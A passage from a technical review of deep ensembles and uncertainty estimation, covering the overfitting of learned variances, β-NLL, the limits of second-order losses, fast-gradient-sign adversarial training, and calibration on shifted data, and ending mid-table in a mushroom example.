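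Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add a minimum variance, for example $10^{-6}$, to prevent numerical problems, but this is not a realistic noise level. With $\sigma^2 = 10^{-6}$, an error of 0.1 on a new input contributes $0.1^2/(2\times 10^{-6}) = 5{,}000$ to the NLL, compared with 0.5 for a variance of 0.01. They warn that maximum-likelihood training might overfit in this way and suggest that a prior on the weights could help. Their own regression networks, which had one hidden layer and were trained for 40 passes through the data, gave satisfactory results without a prior. Overparameterised networks, which have enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, are at greater risk of this overfitting.

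If a network underfits, its learned variance includes its own error as well as the noise. When it instead fits the noise in the training data, the learned variance falls almost to zero, and the total predictive variance is too small unless the spread of the ensemble members' mean predictions makes up the difference.

A third problem arises during training. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a two-output network on a simple sine curve, $0.4\sin(2\pi x)$, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. After ten million updates, the network still fitted only part of the curve and predicted a large variance for the rest. A network trained on squared error found the best fit in 100,000 updates. Changing the optimiser, the architecture or other training settings did not remove the problem.

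The cause lies in the gradient of the NLL with respect to the predicted mean, which is

$$\frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}.$$

Early in training, the network fits roughly a straight line through the curve and sets its variance to match the errors. Then the fit improves on one stretch of the curve, and the variance there shrinks. Say the typical error is now 0.01 on that stretch and 0.3 elsewhere, with matching variances of 0.0001 and 0.09. The gradients are then 100 and 3.3 in size, so the well-fitted points have 30 times as much influence on the next update. Under squared error, the badly fitted points would have 30 times as much. The imbalance grows because every improvement on the well-fitted stretch increases its weight. Seitzer and colleagues calculate that NLL training was equivalent to sampling a point from the badly fitted region with a probability of about $10^{-5}$, compared with $10^{-3}$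 under uniform sampling.

This may explain why, in an early experiment by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, networks with learned variances treated a small sine wave as noise. If all members of an ensemble stop at a similar poor fit, the spread of their predictions will not reveal the error.

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes $(\mu-y)/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary NLL, and setting it to 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. They recommend 0.5, which gives the two groups of points in the example above equal influence. They report that β-NLL is easier to tune than NLL and generally does better on standard regression data, models of physical motion and depth estimation from photographs.

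Down-weighting uncertain points helps when those points are noisy, but no loss can distinguish noisy points from merely difficult ones in advance. On one dataset of moving objects, NLL training failed to fit a fraction of the examples, and these were the most important ones because they recorded physical interactions.

Other remedies also improve the fit of the mean. Nix and Weigend suggested a warm-up period, and in 2025 Sluijterman and colleagues proposed training in two stages. Jiménez and colleagues point out that none of these methods, including β-NLL, changes the optimum derived above. A better mean makes the term $(f-\mu)^2$ smaller, but any remaining error still counts as noise.

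### Why no similar loss exists for epistemic uncertainty

Evidential networks try to learn epistemic uncertainty much as NLL trains a noise output, by adding another output and training it with a suitable loss. For a rain forecast, this output is a second-order distribution $Q$, which is a distribution over possible probabilities of rain. A narrow $Q$ around 70% represents low epistemic uncertainty about the chance of rain, and a wider $Q$ represents more. The predictions of a deep ensemble also form a second-order distribution, with equal weight on each member's prediction.

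Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that this approach cannot produce honest estimates of uncertainty because $Q$ has no true value to match. A network can learn the distribution of the weather from rainy and dry days because they are draws from that distribution. But the chance of rain under given conditions is a single fixed number, and no dataset contains draws of it from $Q$. Epistemic uncertainty also depends on the learner's assumptions, since a more flexible model leaves more possibilities open given the same data.

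The simplest second-order loss draws a probability from $Q$, scores it against the outcome and averages over the draws. This loss rewards false certainty. If the true chance of rain is 70% and $Q$ puts half its weight on 50% and half on 90%, both forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.250 (see the table above), so their average is also 0.250. If $Q$ instead puts all its weight on 70%, the expected score falls to 0.210. By Jensen's inequality, moving all of $Q$'s weight to its mean never raises the loss when the underlying score is convex, as the log and Brier scores are.

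The $Q$ with the lowest loss puts all its weight on a single value, however much data there is. For a coin, that value is 70% after seven heads in ten tosses and also after 7,000 heads in 10,000. Bengs and colleagues require only that the uncertainty reported under a second-order loss tends to fall as data accumulate and vanishes in the limit. The averaged loss fails the first requirement because the uncertainty is zero from the start and cannot fall.

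Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman then examined whether any other loss could do better. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), they extend the definition of propriety to second-order distributions, so that a learner whose belief is $Q$ should expect the lowest loss from reporting $Q$. They conclude that there "seems to be no" strictly proper loss of this kind.

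For losses that compare each report with a single outcome, a short argument removes the "seems". Anna is sure that the chance of rain is 70%. Ben thinks that it is either 50% or 90% and finds both equally likely. Each of them expects rain with probability 0.7. Whatever second-order distribution $\hat Q$ they report, and whatever the loss, both calculate the same expected loss:

$$0.7\,L(\hat Q, \text{rain}) + 0.3\,L(\hat Q, \text{dry}).$$

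Any report that is best for Anna is therefore also best for Ben. A strictly proper loss would have to make a narrow report uniquely best for Anna and a wide report uniquely best for Ben, which is impossible.

The theorems in the 2023 paper go further and state that losses meeting certain conditions are not proper even in the weaker sense. One of those conditions is too broad. When there are two outcomes, applying the Brier score to the average of $\hat Q$ gives a loss that meets the condition but is proper in that sense. The practical conclusion still holds, because this loss gives Anna's and Ben's reports the same score and is therefore useless for epistemic uncertainty.

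### Penalties, priors and other replies

Designers of evidential networks knew that averaging alone makes $Q$ too narrow, so they add a penalty, with weight λ, for moving $Q$ away from a uniform distribution. In 2022, Bengs and colleagues tested such a loss, using the Brier score, on a simulated fair coin. The table shows the entropy of the best $Q$, averaged over ten runs. A value of 0 means complete certainty about the coin's bias, and 9.97 means no information about it.

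| Penalty weight λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

After ten tosses, the learner can appear completely certain or almost completely ignorant, depending on a setting that the engineer chose.

A calculation that is not in the paper explains most of these figures. If the penalty counts once for the whole dataset of $N$ tosses, the best $Q$ for large $N$ is roughly a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{\lambda/(2N)}$. The observed share of heads actually varies with standard deviation $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/N}$, where $\theta$ is the coin's true probability of heads. The two standard deviations are equal when $\lambda = 2\theta(1-\theta)$, which is 0.5 for a fair coin but 0.095 for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, so no single $\lambda$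 suits both. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the reported standard deviation for the second coin would be 2.3 times too large. The simulation shows that the reported uncertainty barely depends on $\theta$, with entropies of 2.73 and 2.71 for the two coins after 100,000 tosses at that setting.

Evidential networks usually apply the penalty to every training example instead. The standard deviation is then about $\sqrt{\lambda/2}$ for small λ, regardless of $N$. With λ = 0.02, the learner's standard deviation would be 0.1 after a thousand tosses and still 0.1 after ten million.

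One reply is that a penalty of this kind is Bayesian inference, which is partly right. With the log score, a λ of 1 and a penalty applied only once, the best $Q$ is exactly the Bayesian posterior, and λ is no longer arbitrary. Bengs and colleagues accept this and conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian. The answer then depends on a prior, which cannot come from the data alone.

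Proper scoring rules can also be used to measure uncertainty at the second level, and the negative results do not affect this use. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) derives measures of both kinds of uncertainty from them. These measures start from a second-order distribution, or a set of candidate distributions, that another method has supplied, and do not provide a way to learn either one.

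Jiménez and colleagues discuss an alternative, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, which trains a second model to predict the first model's errors on data held out from training. Epistemic uncertainty is then the predicted loss minus the loss of the best possible predictor. Held-out errors are observable, so the second model can be trained on them, and they include systematic errors that ensemble members share. But the subtraction requires an estimate of the noise, so the method still has to separate noise from model error.

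Data with several outcomes per input would also weaken the argument about Anna and Ben. If two days had exactly the same chance of rain, Anna would put the probability that they have the same weather at 0.58, and Ben would put it at 0.66. A loss that used both days could distinguish their beliefs. Most datasets have no such pairs, but the image collections with many human labels per picture do.

Deep ensembles use no second-order loss. Each member trains separately on NLL or cross-entropy, so no part of the training adjusts the size of the spread. Training the members together on either of the obvious losses would not fix this. The average of the members' separate losses is lowest when every member gives the same best prediction. The loss of their combined prediction depends only on the combination, not on how the members differ. For example, two members that predict a 50% and a 90% chance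 of rain get the same loss as two that both predict 70%. In regression, if the ensemble's prediction is a single Gaussian, the NLL depends only on its mean and total variance. Like coverage, it does not test how that variance is split between noise and spread.

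## Adversarial training as a way to smooth predictions

A proper scoring rule evaluates a network only at its training inputs, so the predictions can change abruptly a short distance away. Adversarial training, the optional step in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' recipe, adds training examples close to the real ones to smooth the predictions there. They hoped that combining it with the ensemble would also make the method more robust on out-of-distribution inputs.

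### The fast gradient sign step

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a quick way to make one, the fast gradient sign method. For an input $x$ with outcome $y$ and loss $\ell(\theta, x, y)$, the altered input is

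$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta,x,y)\right).$$

The gradient measures how the loss responds to each component of the input, such as a pixel. The method uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it moves every input component by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss is roughly linear over this short distance, no other change of at most $\epsilon$ per component raises it more.

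In adversarial training, the network learns from the original and the altered copy together. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues minimise

$$\ell(\theta,x,y) + \ell(\theta,x',y).$$

The copy keeps the original outcome $y$, and the algorithm makes a new copy at every update because the gradient changes with the weights. By default, $\epsilon$ is 1% of each input's range, so a pixel with values from 0 to 255 moves by 2.55. Goodfellow and colleagues had used the same $\epsilon$ for all inputs, which doesn't suit data whose inputs have different units. For handwritten digits, they set it much higher, at 25% of the pixel range.

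Adversarial training is meant to raise the likelihood of the observed outcome throughout a small neighbourhood of each training point. Ideally, the training would include a copy of the point for every combination of upward and downward shifts in its inputs, but $D$ inputs have $2^D$ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and about $10^{236}$ for a digit image of 784 pixels. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that it is better to shift the point in the direction in which the loss grows fastest than in a random direction, which may not raise the loss at all.

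### How much the step costs a linear classifier

The effect is easy to calculate for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Its score is $w \cdot x + b$, and the margin is $m = y(w \cdot x + b)$, which is positive when the classifier is right. The probability of the correct class is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Raising the loss means lowering the margin, so the step is $x' = x - \epsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and the new margin is

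$$m' = m - \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

If a digit image has 784 pixels between 0 and 1 and every weight is 0.5 or −0.5, an adversarial step with $\epsilon = 0.01$ reduces the margin by $0.01 \times 784 \times 0.5 = 3.92$. A margin of 4 falls to 0.08, and the probability of the correct class falls from 98.2% to 52.0%. If each pixel instead moved up or down by 0.01 at random, the shifts would largely cancel. The margin would change by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the probability would typically stay between 97.9% and 98.4%.

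The classifier can reduce the effect of the adversarial step by shrinking weights that contribute little to the margin. This resembles a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the pressure to shrink weights can disappear once the classifier is confident enough. An image with a margin of 8 still has a margin of 4.08 after the step. Doubling $w$ and $b$ raises these margins to 16 and 8.16, which lowers the loss on both the original and the perturbed image. Adversarial training therefore sets no upper limit on confidence for examples that the step can't push across the decision boundary.

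Deep networks follow this arithmetic only loosely. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes adversarial examples to networks behaving almost linearly, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the fast-gradient direction than along random directions.

### Why the step does not make members disagree

Every altered copy lies within $\epsilon$ of a training input. In the cubic example, the inputs lie between −4 and 4 and the step is at most 0.08, so no copy lies beyond ±4.08. The loss therefore contains no term at $x = 6$, and it would be the same whether two members predicted 216 and 160 there or both predicted 160.

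Training near the data can still alter predictions far away, because the same weights produce both. A linear classifier is the extreme case, since any change in its weights affects its scores everywhere. If the classes overlap and no input feature is redundant, logistic regression has a single best solution, with or without the adversarial term. Members that start from different weights all reach that solution when fully trained. Adversarial training therefore changes their distant predictions in the same way, and their mutual information is zero at every input.

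The members of a deep ensemble differ because neural networks have many solutions, and adversarial training may change how much they differ. But nothing in the loss rewards them for differing. Each member is trained to predict the observed outcomes, just in a slightly larger region. Goodfellow and colleagues compare adversarial training to asking for labels at new points from a labeller who copies them from nearby points, but there are no nearby labels to copy far from the data.

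### The 2017 results

The clearest benefit came on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial training improved accuracy, NLL and the Brier score at every ensemble size Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried. As a control, they trained other ensembles on copies of the images perturbed in random directions, and these did worse than the adversarially trained ones. The benefit also appeared with a smaller network and with a convolutional one, a type designed for images.

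On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, adversarial training helped a single network slightly, and the benefit faded as the ensemble grew. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest that adversarial training might not move the decision boundary much when the classes are well separated, but they did not test this. The linear example supports the idea, because the penalty from adversarial training hardly matters when margins are large.

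Adversarial training also slightly raised predictive entropy on images of unseen classes. Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty, so it could have risen without the ensemble members disagreeing more.

In regression, adversarial training made little difference to a single network with a learned variance on most datasets. The NLL on Energy improved from 1.61 to 1.51, but this change was smaller than the error bars of ±0.40 and ±0.28. On Boston housing, Concrete, Kin8nm, Power plant and Protein, the NLL changed by at most 0.04 in either direction. On Naval propulsion, however, it worsened from −5.65 to −4.08, far more than the error bars of ±0.28 and ±0.13. If the learned variances matched the errors both with and without adversarial training, the typical standard deviation became about 4.8 times as large.

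The copied outcomes may explain this. Suppose journey time is exactly two minutes per kilometre and the distances in the data span 50 kilometres. The step moves a trip by half a kilometre but keeps its journey time, so the altered copy is wrong by one minute. If the network still predicts the correct line, half of its training examples have a squared error of 1 and the other half have none. The best constant learned variance is then 0.5 instead of 0. This error would hardly matter on noisy data, but the outcomes for Naval propulsion seem to contain almost no noise. In such a case, smoothing raises the ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, not the spread between its members' predictions.

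Lakshminarayanan and colleagues omit the regression scores for five networks with adversarial training because they were "very similar" to the scores without it. They conclude that adversarial training helps on some datasets for some metrics but is "not strictly necessary in all cases".

### A later test on deep ensembles

*Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tested ensembles, with and without adversarial training, on data outside the training range. Each ensemble had four networks with learned variances. Jain and colleagues withheld the examples with the highest 5% of outcomes as an out-of-distribution test set. In a separate task, estimating people's ages from photographs, the oldest 10% formed the test set. The table shows the average NLL. The outcomes were rescaled, so these scores are not comparable with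 those from 2017.

| Dataset | Out-of-distribution, without step | Out-of-distribution, with step | In-distribution, without step | In-distribution, with step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 1.591 | 1.243 | −0.901 | −0.937 |
| Concrete | −0.831 | −0.915 | −1.075 | −1.129 |
| Energy | −1.590 | −1.784 | −2.426 | −2.517 |
| Kin8nm | −1.980 | −1.970 | −1.305 | −1.315 |
| Naval propulsion | −2.580 | −1.380 | −2.735 | −1.513 |
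| Power plant | −1.734 | −1.731 | −1.521 | −1.525 |
| Protein | 1.162 | 1.178 | −0.514 | −0.519 |
| Ages from photographs | 1.310 | 1.235 | −0.219 | −0.242 |

Across all nine tabular datasets in the study, which also included wine and yachts, the out-of-distribution NLL improved on five and worsened on four. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between random splits. On Boston housing, for example, the standard deviations across splits are 0.68 and 0.69. The large loss on Naval propulsion appeared again, this time in a full ensemble and on familiar inputs as well as out-of-distribution ones. As with the 2017 scores, the improvements don't show whether the spread became more accurate.

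Jain and colleagues also tried an adversarial step that does target the spread. It starts from a random point in the input space and moves towards lower spread, and training then encourages disagreement among the members there. The out-of-distribution NLL was better than with the ordinary step on the photographs (1.155) but worse on Boston housing (1.517). On Naval propulsion it was −2.629, so the large loss did not occur. Unlike the fast gradient sign step, this method can create disagreement far from the data, because its training loss includes points there.

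### Calibration of single networks

Most later evidence comes from single classifiers, often trained with a stronger form of adversarial training that takes several steps to make each adversarial copy of an input. Researchers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

Some evidence suggests that adversarial training may improve calibration. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that predictions tend to be worse calibrated on inputs where a small perturbation easily changes the answer. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with standard counterparts. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it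 reports a mean expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.19 for the adversarially trained networks and 0.67 for the standard ones.

The second figure is too high for an ordinary ECE. Standard networks usually classify over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The average confidence of such a network can exceed its accuracy by at most 0.10, so its ECE can't be higher than that unless it is sometimes underconfident. Grabinski and colleagues define ECE with an adjustable power that can give the largest gaps more weight, which may explain the high figure. Some of their adversarially trained networks also had extra training data that the counterparts lacked. The researchers conclude that adversarially trained networks are consistently less overconfident, but not always better calibrated on unaltered images.

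The more recent evidence on unaltered images is slightly unfavourable. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025) studied 326 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In 11 matched pairs, adversarial training raised the average calibration error, which combined ECE with a related measure, from 0.0056 to 0.0068, though the evidence for this increase is weak (p < 0.2). Accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, a much clearer effect. Across all the classifiers, adversarial robustness did not correlate significantly with calibration.

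Adversarial training can improve calibration on corrupted images even when it worsens calibration on clean ones. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) used small perturbations, as the 2017 recipe does, to train networks on CIFAR-10. This training raised the ECE from 2.9% to 3.9% on clean images but lowered it from 16.6% to 10.8% on corrupted ones. All the CIFAR-10 networks were still overconfident.

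### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Better calibration on corrupted images does not imply better detection of unfamiliar objects. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different training, measuring AUROC on eight sets of unfamiliar images. Most of the networks with accuracy below the standard network's 76.19% were adversarially trained. Among all the networks below that accuracy, the less accurate ones also tended to detect unfamiliar images less well (rank correlation 0.38). The link was steepest for scores based on the network's confidence. Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training compresses the differences between class scores, which these methods rely on. They did not test ensembles, so the result does not show how well disagreement between members would detect unfamiliar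 images.

Adversarial training can target unfamiliar inputs if the training includes some. In a two-dimensional example, *HALO* (2025) shows that a network had to train on attacked outliers, as well as adversarially on the known classes, to detect outliers when an attacker altered the inputs. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes a related method, adversarial confidence enhanced training, which searches outside the training distribution for inputs with high confidence and trains the network to be uncertain about them. Training every member of an ensemble this way would raise predictive entropy on such inputs, but the mutual information would be zero if all members learned to output equal probabilities for all classes.

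### Whether later ensembles kept the step

Descriptions of deep ensembles from 2022 to 2025 differ on whether adversarial training is part of the method. *Data-SUITE* (2022) lists it as an important feature of the method, while *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) calls it a "further modification". *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats "deep" and "adversarial" ensembles as two separate methods.

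Other recent work leaves out adversarial training. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the recipe as random initialisation plus NLL training, and *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* describes members that differ only in their random seeds. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), which predicts the results of simulated car-bumper crashes, trains ten networks that differ only in initial weights and data order. It uses neither adversarial copies nor learned variances. Omitting adversarial training also roughly halves the computation per update.

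## How ensembles behave on unfamiliar inputs

In most experiments since 2017, an ensemble's total uncertainty has risen on unfamiliar inputs, but often too little to match the errors. On familiar inputs, it can be too large.

### Classes missing from the training data

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ran three tests with images of classes that were absent from the training data. They trained networks on MNIST's digits and tested them on NotMNIST, a collection of letters in the same image format. They trained others on SVHN's house numbers and tested them on CIFAR-10's photographs. For the third test, they trained only on ImageNet's dogs and tested on its other categories. None of the classes a network could choose was correct, so a good model should give them all similar probabilities. With ten classes, equal probabilities have an entropy of 3.32 bits.

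On known classes, predictive entropy was low for both the ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, which reruns one network with random units switched off. On the letters, entropy rose much faster with the number of networks than with the number of dropout runs, and dropout still gave almost certain predictions for some letters. The results for CIFAR-10 were similar. The ImageNet test did not include dropout, but entropy on images without dogs again rose with the number of networks.

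The rise comes partly from averaging, because disagreement among $M$ members can make the entropy of their averaged prediction up to $\log_2 M$ bits higher than their average entropy. If one network is certain that a letter B is an 8 and another is certain that it is a 3, their averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. Five networks that are certain of five different digits reach 2.32 bits, but five that are all certain of an 8 stay at 0. The rise therefore shows that the members disagreed about many letters, but it doesn't show that they disagreed enough. They agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

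Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then mixed digits and letters and measured accuracy on only the predictions above a chosen confidence. Every prediction for a letter is wrong, so confident predictions for letters lower the accuracy. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 of each, is at least 90% confident about 950 digits, and gets all 950 right. If it is also that confident about 50 letters, its accuracy above the threshold is 95%. With 450 such letters, its accuracy is 68%. The ensemble's accuracy at high confidence stayed much higher than that of Monte Carlo dropout.

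All these tests compared methods on total uncertainty, so they neither isolate the members' disagreement nor show that the ensemble's entropy was high enough.

A test on DNA sequences comes closer to measuring the shortfall. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks to classify sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mixture that included sequences from 60 other classes. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were correct. A calibrated model would have been right on at least 90% of those predictions. The figure depends on the share of sequences from unseen classes, but the ensemble's total uncertainty was clearly too small for this mixture.

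### Corrupted images and other shifts

Ovadia and colleagues also tested inputs that differ from the training data but still have a correct answer. They applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur, to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, each at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the corruption became more intense.

The table shows the ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The quartiles are computed over all corrupted versions of a test set. Temperature scaling adjusts a single network's confidence with one number fitted on familiar data.

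| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

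The ensemble's advantage is largest where calibration is worst. Even so, its confidence was off by at least 11 points on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets. At the lower quartile, dropout did slightly better than the ensemble on both datasets. ECE doesn't measure the direction of the error, so the ensemble's 3.1 points at that quartile could reflect too little confidence rather than too much.

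The ranking varied with the kind of data. On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, an approximate Bayesian method called stochastic variational inference did best, although it was hard to train on larger problems. On a dataset of 37 million examples for predicting ad clicks, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing category labels with random ones. Ensembles had the best Brier score until more than 60% of the labels were replaced, when dropout overtook them. Despite their better predictions, ensembles were no better calibrated than a single network on this dataset, with a median ECE of 10.0 points compared with 9.7.

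Lakshminarayanan helped create this benchmark, but a separate group also found that ensembles did better than dropout. In *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019) trained networks on computer-generated street scenes and tested them on real ones, a single large shift rather than a graded one. In one task, estimating the distance to every point in a scene, calibration improved as the ensemble grew but worsened as dropout used more runs.

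In the other task, the networks labelled each pixel as road, car and so on. As the ensemble grew, it went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident, and then its calibration levelled off. Unfamiliar inputs therefore do not always make an ensemble overconfident.

A simple formula helps to explain why the effect of adding members levels off. If the members' predictions at an input are independent draws with variance $s^2$, the expected spread of $M$ members is

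$$\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)s^2.$$

The expected variance of the members' probabilities is zero for one member, half its limit for two, 80% for five and 94% for sixteen. The 2017 ImageNet scores on known classes follow this pattern closely. Averaging lowers the Brier score by this variance, so five networks should give 89% of the improvement that ten give. The score fell from 0.317 × 10⁻³ for one network to 0.280 × 10⁻³ for five and 0.275 × 10⁻³ for ten, so five gave 88%. Adding members brings the variance closer to its limit but doesn't help if that limit is too low.

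Gustafsson and colleagues also compared ensembles with a reference posterior, which the 2017 cubic experiment did not do. They fitted small networks to a noisy sine curve with training inputs between −3 and 3, drew 1,000 posterior samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and compared predictions between −7 and 7. Ensembles came closer to the posterior than dropout did. With some other optimisers, two more sampling methods came closer still, though their training ran 256 times as long as that of one ensemble member. The comparison used a single distance that combines differences in mean and variance, so it doesn't show whether the ensemble's variance was too small outside the training range.

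### Coverage under shift in regression

The same researchers, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, studied prediction intervals in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023), for which they assembled eight image datasets with numerical outcomes. In one, networks learned to count cells in images with 50 to 150 cells and were then tested on images with 1 to 200. In another, networks learned to estimate the volume of the heart's left ventricle at the end of a contraction, when it is small, and were tested on images of it when full. A third used satellite images to estimate wealth, with different African countries for training and testing.

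In a test of ten methods, including ensembles with learned variances, the 90% intervals were well calibrated when the test data resembled the training data, but all ten methods became highly overconfident on many of the shifted datasets. One of the methods was conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to set the width of its intervals. Its coverage guarantee assumes that the held-out and test data come from the same distribution.

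Errors outside the training range can greatly lower overall coverage. In a hypothetical test set with evenly distributed cell counts, about half of the counts lie outside the training range of 50 to 150. An ensemble with 90% coverage inside that range and none outside would have an overall coverage of about 45%.

### The ratio of spread to error

To test the spread itself rather than the total predictive variance, one can compare it with the error of the averaged prediction:

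$$R = \frac{\sqrt{\text{average spread}}}{\text{RMSE}}.$$

If outcomes contain no noise and the ensemble is large, $R$ should be close to 1. Noise increases the error and lowers $R$ even when the spread is correct, which is why the 2017 song data could not settle the question. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) uses a ratio of error to predicted uncertainty to assess models on a weather-prediction dataset. Weather is noisy too, so this ratio can't isolate epistemic uncertainty unless the noise is known.

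Computer simulations avoid this difficulty because the same input always produces the same output, so any error comes from the network. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* reports a test on simulated car aerodynamics. Five networks trained on 3,252 fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail, learned to predict air pressure and friction across a car's surface. The test used 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and 100 estate cars. The networks did not learn a variance, so the spread among their predictions was the only measure of uncertainty.

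The study divides each error by the ensemble's standard deviation at that point and takes the root mean square, which should be 1. The ratio of spread to error in the table is the inverse of this value. The pressure figures are relative to those for fastbacks.

| Measure | Fastbacks (familiar) | Notchbacks | Estate cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error divided by standard deviation | 3.05 | 3.22 | 3.24 |
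| Ratio of spread to error | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 68.1% | 66.2% | 66.6% |
| Pressure error | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.35 |
| Standard deviation for pressure | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| AUROC against fastbacks | n/a | 0.56 | 0.88 |

Most of the shortfall was already present on familiar shapes. Errors on new fastbacks were about three times as large as the ensemble's standard deviation implied, and the overall ratio fell only slightly on the other body styles.

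Part of this shortfall comes from using only five members. Suppose the members' predictions and the true value were all draws from the same Gaussian, so that the spread of a very large ensemble would be exactly right. The squared error of a five-member average would be 1.2 times the Gaussian's variance on average. If the variance is estimated with divisor $M-1$, noise in that estimate would double the average ratio of squared error to variance. The figure in the top row of the table would therefore be $\sqrt{1.2 \times 2} \approx 1.55$ instead of 1, and the 95% intervals would contain about 85% of the outcomes.

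The observed 3.05 is about twice 1.55. By this calculation, which is not in the study, the standard deviation on fastbacks was about half what it should have been, and the spread about a quarter. The Gaussian assumption makes this a rough estimate, but the ensemble's small size doesn't seem to account for the whole shortfall.

For pressure alone, the shift from fastbacks to estate cars raised the error by 35% but the standard deviation by only 11%, so the ratio of standard deviation to error fell by 18%. This drop is much less visible in the overall ratio because that also covers three components of friction, whose errors rose by only 5% to 13%.

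Estate cars are also a real example of good detection with too small a spread. The ensemble distinguished them from fastbacks better than the two other methods in the study, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.72 and 0.65. But its uncertainty about pressure lagged further behind its error than theirs did. Multiplying every standard deviation by a constant fitted on familiar cars brought coverage close to 95% for all three body styles but could not correct this lag.

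How far the ratio of uncertainty to error falls depends on the shift. In another test in the same study, networks predicted the airflow around aircraft wing sections at steeper and shallower angles than those in the training data. For Monte Carlo dropout, the ratio fell to 77% of its value on familiar inputs, compared with 87% for pressure on estate cars. For a method based on Gaussian processes, it fell to 70%, compared with 84%. An ensemble's ratio might also fall further on the wing sections, but the study didn't test one there.

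The benchmarks that Gillis and Trappenberg cite in favour of ensembles date largely from 2019 and 2020. The 2026 car data also show how large the gap is between the ensemble's spread and its error, but they cover only one ensemble of five networks and one kind of simulation.

### Why averaging calibrated members makes them underconfident

On familiar data, an ensemble can instead overestimate uncertainty. Suppose two networks classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and half of the mushrooms are edible. One network relies on the cap and the other on the stem, and their errors are independent within each class. Each network assigns every mushroom either a 0.8 or a 0.2 probability of being edible. Both are perfectly calibrated, so 80% of the mushrooms to which a network assigns 0.8 are edible. The table shows the results for 1,000 mushrooms.

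| Members' probabilities of "edible" | Averaged probability | Mushrooms | Actually edible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 340 | 320 (94%) |
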